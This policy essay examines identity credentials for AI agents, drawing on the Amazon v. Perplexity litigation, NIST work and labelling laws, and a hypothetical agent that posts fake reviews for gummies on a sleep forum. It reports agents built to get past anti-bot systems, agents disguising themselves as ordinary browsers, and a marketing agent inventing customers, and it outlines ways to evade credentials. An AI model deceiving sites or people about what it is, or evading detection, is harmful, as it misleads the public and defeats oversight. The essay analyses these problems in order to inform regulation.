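OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, but few others seem to have followed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that, by default, most do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Developers built some of them to get past anti-bot systems and imitate human browsing.

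Official work on these credentials is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on how to apply existing identity technology to them. Its proposed project focuses on agents that organisations run on their own systems, such as coding assistants. It may produce methods that forums can use, but the project does not directly address a stranger's agent posting in a public discussion.

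Lawmakers have mostly focused on labels. The state disclosure laws and Article 50 of the EU AI Act require some form of notice or marking, but not a credential that traces an agent to its owner. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require chatbots to tell people that they are not human. It would also make chatbot companies check users' ages, but it would do less to identify the business behind a chatbot than to identify the people using it.

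### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon already requires agents to identify themselves. Its terms of service let them do this through the user-agent string and bar them from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped inside those accounts and presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon said it could not tell the assistant's activity from a human customer's.

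A federal judge in California granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. The appeals court paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August the court threw the injunction out because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant's failure to identify itself did not change that result. MediaPost quotes the court's view that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the assistant.

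The decision covers only the federal hacking law and its California counterpart. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that it leaves open other claims, such as breach of contract. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

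Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, partly because Muse did not identify itself while browsing. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the product. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon evidently recognised Muse even though it did not identify itself, but a small sleep forum has far fewer resources for detecting agents.

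The forum could copy Amazon's rule and require every agent to identify itself. The gummy agent's first comment would break that rule, and the forum could close the account without going to court. But to sue for breach of contract, the forum would need to know who ran the agent, and the agent lacks the credential meant to reveal that.

### Where the chain breaks

The easiest way around most of these designs is to use a person's account. An agent in an employee's browser can share the employee's passwords and cookies (the small files that keep someone logged in). Educated Guesswork says of such an agent that "it's basically the user". Its posts reach a forum from a familiar device with a normal login. A personhood check makes this worse in one respect, because forum members may trust the employee's account more once it has passed.

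An employee can hide an agent's role even more simply by asking it for 600 comments and pasting them into the forum by hand. The signature on a web request covers only the delivery of a message, so it is lost when someone retypes or pastes the words elsewhere. Hidden marks in the text might survive, but people can remove them.

A seller can also run an open-weight model on its own computer, in which case no hosting company issues an identifier or keeps a customer record. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for encryption. This would help honest hobbyists get a credential. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a website, so a similar service for agents would not reveal who the applicant was.

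Operators abroad can obtain genuine credentials. If an overseas issuer has verified that a shell company owns the agent marketing the gummies, the forum receives a valid signature, but the FTC gets only the name of a company with no staff or assets. The forum can still use the credential to block everything from that company, but the credential is less help to a buyer who wants a $30 refund.

Stolen and rented credentials can point to the wrong person. Marketers can already buy accounts, as TruHeight's contractor did when it bought 156 for its fake profiles. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that somebody copied their identifier. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

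Platforms could restrict every account that lacks a credential, but the usual restriction, a limit on how often an account can post, would not stop the gummy campaign. Its 40 accounts post 600 comments over 30 days, or one comment per account every two days. A limit strict enough to stop Marie would also silence most of the forum's real members.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

People on a sleep forum discuss depression, medicines and failing marriages, and many would not do so under their own names. An identity requirement for agents affects them too, because the forum may have to check humans to find the accounts that need an agent credential, and because some members use AI to write or translate their posts.

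Chan and colleagues list the dangers of reduced anonymity: strangers may publish someone's home address, whistleblowers may keep quiet, and people may stop voicing unusual ideas. Even an identifier without a name can expose the agent's user. If an agent shows the same number to a pharmacy, a forum and a bank, the three can combine their records, much as advertisers do with tracking cookies. Using a different number for each site would prevent that but make it harder to link the parts of a campaign that ran on several sites.

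South Korea tried something close to a universal rule in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it saw no clear evidence that the number of illegal posts had fallen.

A similar law in the US would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. Because advertising has less protection than political speech, courts would be more likely to accept a credential rule for marketing agents than one for every agent that posts an opinion.

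### The power of gatekeepers

Whoever issues or checks credentials can also use them to shut people out. Amazon, for example, has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away, since an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. If an agent gets blocked for identifying itself, its maker loses customers and so has a reason to hide the agent's identity.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. The digital-rights group EFF also supported Perplexity. Educated Guesswork argues that if a site can dictate which software its visitors use, it can also ban ad blockers.

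Amazon argues that customers' passwords and payment details are at risk, and that it cannot protect accounts from software it cannot recognise. The court found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing in this case, but the concern is reasonable for agents in general. Under one compromise, a shop would know when it was dealing with an agent but would need a better reason than that to refuse it. Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent acting for a person should have that person's access rights, and that sites should limit how fast it works instead of blocking it.

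This compromise suits shopping agents better than marketing agents, because a customer who is allowed into a shop can reasonably send software instead, but nobody has a right to join a forum as 40 different people.

Issuers may also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not make the checks it claimed to. In a 2009 study, Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because sites with the most to hide benefited most from being certified. Dishonest marketers would have the same reason to seek a lax issuer of agent credentials.

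Cost is also a concern, mostly for small sellers. Creating a signing key is free, but staff must spend time proving the company's identity to several issuers, adapting the agent to each platform's system and replacing lost keys. A three-person company has little time to spare. Large advertisers would barely notice the expense and might welcome it if it kept small rivals off a platform.

### Which agents should need a credential

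| Mandate | Who would need a credential | Would it cover Marie? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone whose agent uses the public internet | Yes | It exposes private and harmless uses, and small services would have to run checks |
| Platform-level | Everyone who runs an automated account on a large platform | Only if the forum is big enough | Platforms decide who gets in and may have to check humans as well |
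| Advertiser-only | Sellers, agencies and affiliates that use agents to promote products | Yes | A seller that doesn't register is still hard to find |

Requiring credentials for every agent is the hardest version to justify. The rule would apply to an agent that checks train times as well as to one that invents customers, and the sellers most worth catching could still avoid it by using human accounts. Chan and colleagues also oppose universal requirements. They would begin with large financial transactions and services that let an AI system contact people, which would include forums and email.

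Platforms could introduce their own rules without waiting for legislation. A large platform can require registration, compare accounts and remove those that break the rules. But a volunteer who moderates a forum with 3,000 members has no system for checking signatures, so platform rules could push dishonest campaigns towards such forums.

An advertiser-only rule offers the best trade-off because it affects few private speakers and covers the people who profit. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, is a useful model. It requires online marketplaces to verify the identity, bank details and tax number of anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods totaling $5,000 or more in a 12-month period. A similar threshold for marketing agents would exempt someone selling a few homemade candles but cover the gummy seller, who made 1,000 sales at $30 each.

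Such a rule would also make an unregistered marketing agent illegal whether or not its comments misled anyone. But the regulator would still have to prove that the seller ran the account, so a duty on sellers alone would mostly identify honest sellers.

The rule would work better if it also applied to the companies that rent out marketing agents. There are far fewer of them than sellers, and they already know their customers' names for billing. They could record what each customer's agent writes and keep it for as long as the FTC can sue over it. With a court order, an investigator could ask the main vendors to search their records for Marie's comment. The forum would not have to check anything, and the search would work even if an employee had pasted the comment in by hand, as long as the employee hadn't reworded it.

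The records would contain a lot of private text, so the law would have to limit who could search them and for what purposes. A search would find nothing if the seller ran an open-weight model on its own computer, so an investigator would still have to work from internet addresses, payment records and whatever the seller's staff had put in writing.
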